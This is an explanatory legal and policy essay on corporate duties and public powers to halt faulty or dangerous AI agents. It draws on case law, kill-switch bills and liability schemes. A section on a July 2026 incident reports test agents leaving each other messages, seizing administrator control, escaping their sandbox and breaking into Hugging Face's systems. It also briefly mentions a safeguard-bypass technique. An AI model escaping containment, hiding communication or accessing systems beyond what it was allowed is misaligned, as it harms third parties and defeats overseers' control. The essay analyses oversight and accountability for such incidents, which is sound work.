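In the United States, a company usually owes nothing for failing to stop somebody else's agent in time. The main exceptions are for companies that created or control the danger, have a special responsibility for the people involved, are required by statute to act, or promised to act. Even then, the victim must prove that an earlier halt would have prevented the loss. A new EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries and property damage from faulty software, but it excludes most of the business losses that follow a late halt.

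### When a company must stop a harm

American and English courts distinguish between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation generally has no duty to protect people from harm by others unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or helped create the danger. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed, even though the athletes said it could have made the governing body protect them. By the same reasoning, a company's ability to stop an agent doesn't by itself create a duty to stop it.

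Someone who controls the source of a danger can have a duty to deal with it. In *Goldman v. Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall tree on a farm in Western Australia. The owner had the tree cut down, then left it to burn out instead of dousing it with water. The wind rose, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held him liable because he knew about the fire and could have put it out at little cost. A company that discovers a dangerous agent on its own servers is in a similar position, though the fire damaged property and agents mostly cause financial losses.

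The duty often begins when a company learns, or should have learned, of the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

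A woman suing OpenAI accuses the company in her *Complaint* (2026) of negligence and of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously. She alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she wins, a model provider that receives a credible warning about a user may have to act on it.

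But knowledge is rarely enough without a closer connection to the harm. After a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State group use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), noting that the family had identified no duty on such companies to cut off customers they learned were using the service for illegal ends.

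Legislatures can create the duty directly. The US Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid report, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes. In the EU, companies that use high-risk AI systems will have to suspend them in some circumstances, from December 2027 at the earliest.

Usually, only the person who received a promise can sue when it is broken. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had agreed with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company failed to supply enough water, and the fire spread and destroyed a warehouse. New York's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue over the company's promise to the city. If a cloud host promised a business that it would stop a faulty agent within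 five minutes but took longer, a supplier who lost money during the delay would probably be unable to sue over that promise too.

### Who had to stop the purchasing agents?

In the purchasing case, the companies that could stop the most agents have the weakest duties to do so.

| Company | When it would learn of the loop | Duty to halt in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When it checks its orders or bills | Clear if its agents harm others |
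| Model provider | When somebody reports repeat orders | Arguable if its model caused the fault |
| Cloud host | When somebody reports repeat orders | Doubtful without a promise |
| Card network | When banks or customers report repeat orders | Very doubtful without a promise |

An operator cannot easily blame its agent. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the four hundred operators are also the main victims of the loop. If one of them ignored its own bills for an hour, a court would probably reduce the damages it could recover from others.

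The model provider's liability depends on the source of the fault. If it released an update that made the agents forget completed orders, it created the danger. If the operators' own programs were faulty, the provider could argue that it only supplied a service to the people responsible. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that if American courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to make its developers pay without proof of fault. A business seeking compensation would then have to show that the provider was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. As with a wrongful halt, it would also face the contract's cap on damages and the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.

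Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. American law makes it difficult to hold hosts liable when the harm comes from content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and he received death threats. He complained repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even if it had been slow to remove the posts. A host could cite that decision if an agent on its servers posted lies about someone. The decision fits duplicate orders less well, because the complaint about them doesn't concern publishing.

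The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for a customer's illegal content or activity until the host knows about it. The host must then act quickly to keep that protection. This rule could discourage hosts from looking for illegal content or activity, so the Act also lets them investigate voluntarily in good faith without losing the protection. A host that waits too long loses the protection, but it has to pay the victim only if a national law makes it liable.

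Payment companies owe more to their own customers than to outsiders. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of erotic photographs sued Visa and Mastercard because they kept processing payments for websites that sold stolen copies. The Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the networks, partly because the copying did not happen on their systems.

In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty to question a customer's clear instructions to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, even though fraudsters had tricked her into sending it. But the court let her pursue a claim that the bank had done too little to recover the money once it knew of the fraud. A British bank that ignored a business's request to block a looping agent would therefore be at greater risk of liability than one that failed to spot the loop.

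The investors suing Circle over the Drift theft have a harder case than a bank's customer would, unless they can point to a promise Circle made to them. Circle had the power to freeze the stolen coins, but the investors still have to establish that it owed them a duty to do so.

### Proving that an earlier halt would have helped

A claimant must also show what an earlier halt would have changed. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex that had known security problems. The men might have lived there, so she could not show that more guards or working gates would probably have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court therefore rejected her claim against the owners.

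Suppose a marketplace reports the purchasing loop to the model provider at minute 10. A careful provider would check the report in five minutes and stop the agents at minute 15, but this one waits until minute 30. The loop costs $30 million. The provider's delay accounts for at most the last $15 million, because even a careful provider would not have prevented the rest.

If a fifth of the agents would have switched to another company's model and continued ordering, the avoidable loss falls to $12 million, or $30,000 for the average business. Under a contract that caps damages at one month's fees, or $1,000, that business would recover at most a thirtieth of this loss. It would also need the provider's records to prove when the warning arrived and how the staff responded.

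### Stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a test in which agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity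 tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, parts of which the agents compromised between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. The company closed the vulnerability, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose model was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after it was detected. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

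Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, when another alert led staff to investigate. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which connected the two investigations.

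OpenAI then blocked the test from running. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack, but it did not find and shut down the last related version until 29 July. If an outside authority had ordered a halt on 20 July, it would have needed a way to check that OpenAI had found every copy.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That does not establish negligence, because a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done with the information available at the time. The June alert weakens OpenAI's defence because its staff considered a halt and decided against it. The July alert weakens it further, since by then the company knew that agents had taken over part of its network. OpenAI can reply that it did interrupt the tests, and that the agents escaped afterwards through a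 different, previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI should have kept the tests stopped until it had rebuilt the sandbox, which would probably have prevented the attack.

Schneier, a computer security expert, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The main difficulty is that a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and misjudging an alert is a different kind of fault.

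### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in state court in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community.

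Several of the alleged failures concern stopping the agents. California says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and "ignored or missed signs" over several weeks that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, misleading the public about its safeguards and refusing to give investigators enough information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

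California and OpenAI describe the discovery of the attack differently. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In a statement published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The technical report supports part of each account, because OpenAI's monitoring found the July intrusion into its own network, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to connect that intrusion to the attack. California may not need to win this argument, since the alerts on 27 June and 5 July came before the attack on Hugging Face.

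California wants a court to penalize OpenAI, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counts them. Those penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would normally have to sue separately to recover its losses.

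OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are also seeking answers from the company.

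Public nuisance is useful to the state because a court can order a defendant to remove a continuing danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that three companies had to pay to deal with lead paint in homes built before 1951, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance to the making and selling of lawful products, and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid drugs.

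OpenAI could argue that it has shut down the model and ended the danger. California's count of more than 80 incidents suggests otherwise, but the count alone doesn't show how serious they were or how quickly OpenAI stopped them. If California proves that OpenAI repeatedly let tests continue after clear warnings, the state will have a good case for an order setting stricter conditions for stopping and resuming tests.

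### What the EU's Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, even if they were not negligent. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including cloud-based AI systems, but exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

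Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after it had sold the product. The new directive limits this defence when the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by being able to supply updates. The manufacturer can then be liable for a defective update, or for failing to provide an update needed to keep the product safe. If a company knows that its home agent is overheating boilers and can disable that function remotely, it would arguably be liable for failing to do so.

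The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer withholds that evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned during normal use. A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability under the directive by contract. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a model provider might have to pay when its model causes harm through another company's agent.

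But only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| If the home agent causes a fire | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Burns or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to the house | Yes |
| Destroyed family photographs on a computer | Yes |
| Damage to equipment used only for work | No |
| A company's lost profits | No |

The purchasing businesses therefore cannot use the directive to recover the cost of unwanted paper. They would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025.

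### Knight Capital's faulty orders

US securities law gives brokers a clearer duty to stop faulty orders. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large stock trading firm, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about ten times as much per minute as was lost in the purchasing loop.

The fault was very similar. Knight had left old, unused code in its system. That code had once counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the counting function elsewhere. An employee then failed to install a new program on one of Knight's eight servers. Customers' orders sent to that server activated the old code, which kept sending more orders even after the customers' orders had been filled, because it no longer counted completed trades. It turned 212 customer orders into more than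 four million trades.

Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While trading continued, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the other seven servers. This activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have automated controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to a control that could stop the orders. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Like the London Metal Exchange's fine, the penalty was for poor preparation and did not compensate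 anyone.

Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so the company bore most of the loss and needed a $400 million rescue. The market access rule required Knight to have controls in place before any fault appeared, so the SEC did not have to decide exactly when Knight should have stopped trading. In the United States, companies that run AI purchasing agents have no general duty to install similar controls.

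### Nasdaq's decision to keep trading Facebook shares

Facebook first sold its shares to the public on Nasdaq on 18 May 2012. Nasdaq's computers had to calculate an opening price from the waiting orders, but traders kept cancelling orders during the calculation, which made the system start again. Nasdaq's managers decided to go ahead, staff bypassed one of the software's checks, and trading began about half an hour late.

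The bypass left more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours. Many traders did not know whether they had bought or sold shares, and firms that traded on Nasdaq estimated their losses at as much as $500 million. In 2013, Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty to settle the SEC's case. It also set up a fund of up to $62 million for member firms.

Investors sued Nasdaq as well. In December 2013, Judge Robert Sweet of the federal court in Manhattan held that regulatory immunity barred their claims over Nasdaq's failure to halt trading. But he allowed claims that Nasdaq had negligently designed and tested its software, because he considered that work part of its business. Nasdaq settled for $26.5 million in 2015.

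A marketplace for goods would not have Nasdaq's immunity, but the distinction could still help its customers. A judge may hesitate to second-guess a decision made in an emergency, especially when both halting and waiting could cause harm. Customers may find it easier to prove that the marketplace ignored a known software fault weeks earlier.

### An illustration of when a company would stop

Let *p* be the probability that a fault is real, *L* the loss that a halt would avert, minus the disruption it causes, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. A halt averts an expected loss of *p* × *L* and has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so society can expect to gain from a halt when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

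Suppose a needless halt costs $2 million and stopping a real fault prevents a $50 million loss. A company that considered only what it would have to pay might decide very differently from one that considered everyone's losses.

| Who pays | Cost of a needless halt to the decision-maker | Cost of not halting a real fault to the decision-maker | Halt if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, counting all losses | $2 million | $50 million | About 4% |
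| Company liable for all of *C* and 2% of *L* | $2 million | $1 million | About 67% |
| Company immune for wrongful halts, but liable for 2% of *L* | Nothing | $1 million | 0% |
| Company liable for 2% of both | $40,000 | $1 million | About 4% |

The 2% figure is realistic for a company with a low liability cap, since CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta limits its liability to less than 2% of the airline's claimed loss. If the chance of a real fault were 50%, a company liable for all of *C* and 2% of *L* would wait, even though waiting would cost society $25 million on average, compared with $1 million for halting.

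Immunity for wrongful halts would instead lead the company to stop agents on any suspicion. If the chance of a real fault were 1%, a halt would cost lawful users about $2 million on average and avert an expected loss of $500,000.

A company liable for 2% of both losses would choose the same threshold as society, because its share of each is equal. But its liability would be so small that other income could easily change its decision. A marketplace that kept a 5% commission on $50 million of unwanted orders would earn $2.5 million by waiting and owe only $1 million for the delay. It would therefore have a financial reason not to halt, even if it were certain that the fault was real.

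## Who should hold the power to halt, and on what conditions?

Companies should be able to stop agents in the first minutes, because nobody else can act as quickly. A public authority should decide on halts that must bind several companies or last more than a few hours, under a law that limits when and how it may act. As of December 2026, no country has such a law. Perez's proposal comes closest, but it includes little about who pays for mistakes.

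### What would make a halt legitimate

A lawful halt can still give the people it affects no good reason to accept it. After the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had published no threshold for such an order and no technical finding to support it. He wants any future halt to have a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest it and independent checks.

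If the criteria for a halt are published, companies know what to avoid and officials have a harder time singling out a company they dislike. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the June order came during a separate legal fight between Anthropic and the government over military uses of its models. It also notes that the technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls. These facts don't prove a political motive, but it is hard to rule one out without published criteria. The institute warns that any later administration could use the same power against a company it found inconvenient.

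The evidence should also be open to challenge. The government saw the technique behind the June order as a serious threat, but CEPA (2026), a think tank on US-European relations, considers it ordinary defensive work. An independent reviewer could have compared the two accounts early in the halt. The reviewer could examine the evidence in private if publishing it would help attackers.

A halt should be no broader than the danger requires, partly because defenders may depend on the same system. Krikorian reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model. More than 80 security leaders called the June shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders while attackers could find similar ones elsewhere. This is a strong objection to withdrawing a model that might be misused, but a weaker one to stopping particular agents that are already causing harm.

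A time limit makes the authority justify continuing the halt, instead of leaving users to prove that it should end.

Users abroad need protection too, since they cannot vote out the officials who cut them off. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that members of the British Parliament pointed out that the June shutdown had cut off hospitals, researchers and businesses. An American statute could require notice to foreign customers and let them send evidence to the reviewer. It could also give hospitals a few hours to switch models, unless the danger is immediate.

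### Companies acting under their own rules

Companies can see their own systems and don't have to wait for an official. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had become dangerously good at cyberattacks, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, Perez recounts. Customers can act too, and some businesses already ask AI suppliers for a contractual ability to stop their systems, according to a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026).

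The main objection is that a company would be judging itself. Perez points out that a developer designs the tests and interprets the results while its own money and reputation are at stake. He also finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delays to development or release, but do not commit the companies to being able to stop a model already in use. A company also cannot impose its rules on another company's servers or marketplace.

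### A government department with emergency powers

Representatives Lieu and Moran would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). With one department in charge, it is clear who should act, and the public knows whom to blame. Supporters also think the power would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in a statement from Lieu's office.

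The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order, and would require the department to verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The EU's AI Act lacks this useful feature.

But the Secretary is a political appointee, and Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit for an order or conditions for resuming service. The bill's list of incidents limits the Secretary less than it seems to, because he or she could stretch "loss of control" to cover many ordinary faults. The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House, according to Broadband Breakfast.

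### Anthropic's proposal for testing under a statute

Two days before the government's letter to Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of government power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The government could block or reverse a model's release if independent tests showed an unacceptable risk. These tests would be mandatory for the most powerful models and would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Amodei's proposal also calls for legal safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

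Amodei's proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. The testers could work for a similar agency, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. OpenAI has proposed a weaker system, in which the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

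Amodei's proposal would require an official to base any decision to halt a model on an outside assessment, not on suspicion alone. Critics may suspect Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted. That suspicion is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford the tests, although Amodei would apply them only to models above a certain computing threshold.

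A more serious limitation is that the proposal concerns models, while some faults arise only when a model, a program and a marketplace interact. Testing the model might never reveal the reordering loop, which also has little to do with the four risks.

### Perez's reforms

Perez would leave the controls with the companies that run each halting point and let a public agency order them to use those controls. He argues that a single authority with power over every point would have to contact each company, put the steps in order and check that each had worked. Dividing that power among several agencies would make coordination even harder.

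Voluntary cooperation is also fragile. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, domain registries and others worked together to contain it. One participant said the group couldn't force its members to do anything "because they'd quit".

Perez's reforms have four parts:

- **Usable controls.** Each company would have to keep its halting point working and use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a plan before deployment. They would also need to verify who was ordering a stop, using a mechanism that the agent could not alter.
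- **Emergency orders.** To prevent serious, imminent harm, the agency could order cloud hosts, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity. Each order would give reasons, expire soon unless the agency showed a fresh need, and set conditions for restarting. Affected parties could get prompt review.
- **Access to evidence.** Businesses that use an AI system could see how its provider had tested it. If they presented credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have enforceable rights to inspect models and contest findings.
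- **Fallbacks.** Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service when AI stopped. Some actions would take effect only after a delay, and essential records would stay beyond the agent's reach.

The emergency orders would fill a large gap in the AI Kill Switch Act by letting the agency act before the harm was complete. They could also reach agents that run on downloadable models. Maldonado rightly says that nobody can recall such a model after its release, but a host can still shut down a rented server running it.

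The same reach makes the power more dangerous, because a politically motivated order to a cloud host could take down far more than one company's model. R Street's concern therefore applies even more strongly here. Expiry and prompt review would limit the damage only if the reviewer were independent of the agency. The joint plans could also be expensive for small businesses that change models often, so lawmakers should probably require them only for agents that can cause serious harm.

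The fallbacks would be the most useful part in the purchasing case. If marketplaces held each automated order for an hour before making it final, the businesses could cancel up to $60 million in unwanted orders after discovering the loop. This would slow deliveries, so a marketplace might hold only repeat orders.

### A graduated protocol

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants the government to begin by sending the company a confidential written warning about a flaw. The company would have a fixed time to repair the flaw and show that the repair worked, and it could appeal.

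If the repair failed, regulators would first try something narrower than a shutdown, such as restricting the dangerous capability or limiting the model to approved users. They would start with a global shutdown only if there was a credible risk of catastrophe. Maldonado points out that Mythos 5 returned for about 100 approved American institutions, which suggests that a narrower order was possible from the start.

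This protocol suits a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, but it is too slow for agents already causing harm. Allowing two hours to repair the reordering loop would cost $120 million, and the loop is not catastrophic enough to justify skipping the protocol's warning. For running agents, the authority should order a narrow halt first, then give its reasons and hear the company's reply. It could still use Maldonado's steps to decide whether to widen the halt.

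Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the model's dangerous capability was not already available from open or foreign models. This would prevent pointless restrictions, but it would also let one careless developer weaken the case for restricting everyone else. The test makes little sense for a faulty agent, because stopping the agent ends its harm even if other models could behave the same way.

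### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a much more developed process for deciding when a halted system may restart. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure but let the planes keep flying. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, grounded the Boeing 737 Max planes on 13 March. Some 40 countries had already barred them, and Canada had done so hours earlier, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Until the grounding, the FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the planes were unsafe.

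Elwell acted under a statute that allows immediate orders in an aviation emergency. His order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and more precise satellite data on the flight path, which together suggested similarities between the crashes and a possible shared cause. The FAA did not have to prove that cause before grounding the planes.

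The FAA's grounding order let planes already in the air land, but not take off again. It also allowed flights without passengers to reach storage or repair sites. Anyone with a "substantial interest" had 60 days to ask a court to review the order, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act provides an appeal only for the company that receives the order. But the grounding had no expiry date, so the FAA never had to justify renewing it.

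The planes stayed grounded for 20 months. The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues, most related to software that could push the plane's nose down. In both crashes, the software relied on faulty data from a single sensor and activated repeatedly. Boeing changed it to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and leave pilots enough control to recover.

Boeing and the FAA then had to show that the changes worked. Crews from four airlines took part in the tests, and FAA and Boeing pilots flew a modified plane, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The FAA invited public comments on the design changes and the pilot training. A board of experts who had not worked on the plane's original approval also examined the repairs for the FAA. Using new reviewers mattered because the FAA had approved the faulty design and might have been reluctant to find more mistakes.

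The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to modify each plane, complete the required maintenance and train their pilots before resuming flights (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020). Other countries received the same data from Boeing and decided for themselves when to let the planes return.

Purchasing agents would need similarly separate steps for finding the fault, testing the repair and restarting, though not 20 months. The model provider could run the corrected system on records of past orders and have an outside engineer check the results. The businesses would cancel any queued orders so that the agents did not place them all when they restarted.

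The provider could then restart 100 agents as a ten-minute trial. If they still had the fault, the trial would cost $100,000 in unwanted orders, compared with $10 million if all 10,000 were restarted. Businesses whose agents never had the fault should be able to restart them first, once they have shown their order records.

### Three ways to settle the losses

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, as part of a settlement with the US Justice Department. The airlines could seek compensation from Boeing because its faulty product had caused the grounding. When the halt itself is the mistake, there may be no manufacturer at fault to compensate those who lose money.

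Suppose the model provider mistakenly halts all ten thousand purchasing agents for an hour, costing the four hundred businesses $2 million. A safe harbour, a compensation fund and compulsory insurance would each divide that loss differently.

| | Who pays the $2 million | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for good-faith halts | The businesses | Early halts, including needless ones |
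| Compensation fund | Everyone who contributes to the fund | Early halts, unless the fund charges companies for mistakes |
| Compulsory insurance for businesses, with a $500 excess each | Insurers pay $1.8 million; the businesses pay $200,000 | Spending limits and backup plans, if insurers reward them |

A safe harbour would help most where fear of a lawsuit delays a useful halt. Model providers' contracts already limit what they owe, so they might gain little. Competing marketplaces that halted agents together would gain more, because they could otherwise face triple damages. But as the earlier calculation showed, protecting companies only from claims over mistaken halts would encourage them to stop agents on almost any suspicion.

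US copyright law offers a useful model. An online service that removes material after a copyright complaint is generally protected from claims by the user who posted it. If the user formally objects, the service must usually restore the material 10 to 14 business days later to keep that protection, unless the person who complained goes to court. A similar safe harbour for providers that halt agents would need a much shorter deadline. It might end after 30 minutes unless the provider gave reasons and began checking order records. If the provider did neither, it would owe the businesses $1 million for the second half-hour, provided the law overrode the contract's cap.

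A compensation fund would pay without requiring the businesses to prove fault. The United States already does this for some vaccine injuries, using a tax on vaccines. If 40,000 businesses that use agents each paid $50 a year, the fund could cover the mistaken halt. But if it also covered late halts, a single twenty-minute loop would use up ten years of contributions.

The fund could discourage mistakes by recovering 10% of its payments from the company responsible. The provider would owe $200,000 for the needless one-hour halt, and $1 million if it let a real loop run ten minutes too long. Because the percentage would be the same for both mistakes, only its other income would give the provider a reason to prefer one over the other.

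Compulsory insurance would work only if the law required cover for the businesses' own losses, with no long waiting period. Liability insurance for the provider would pay only if the provider was liable, and the provider's contract often excludes that liability. An insurer that covered both unwanted orders and lost business would want the agents stopped whenever a halt was likely to save more than it cost, but one that covered only unwanted orders would favour halting too often.

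One fault in a model could produce claims from all its customers at once, and insurers have little experience of such losses. The United States faces a similar problem with nuclear power, and requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the costs of an accident beyond what that insurance covers. A law could require insurance for agents above a certain spending limit, since requiring it for every small purchasing agent would be excessive.

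Of the three, insurance would be the easiest to try first, because businesses could buy it voluntarily before legislatures required it. But it would pay only its buyers. A fund could also compensate a school whose paper never arrived, although it would need a strict limit on such claims to avoid paying everyone further down the supply chain.
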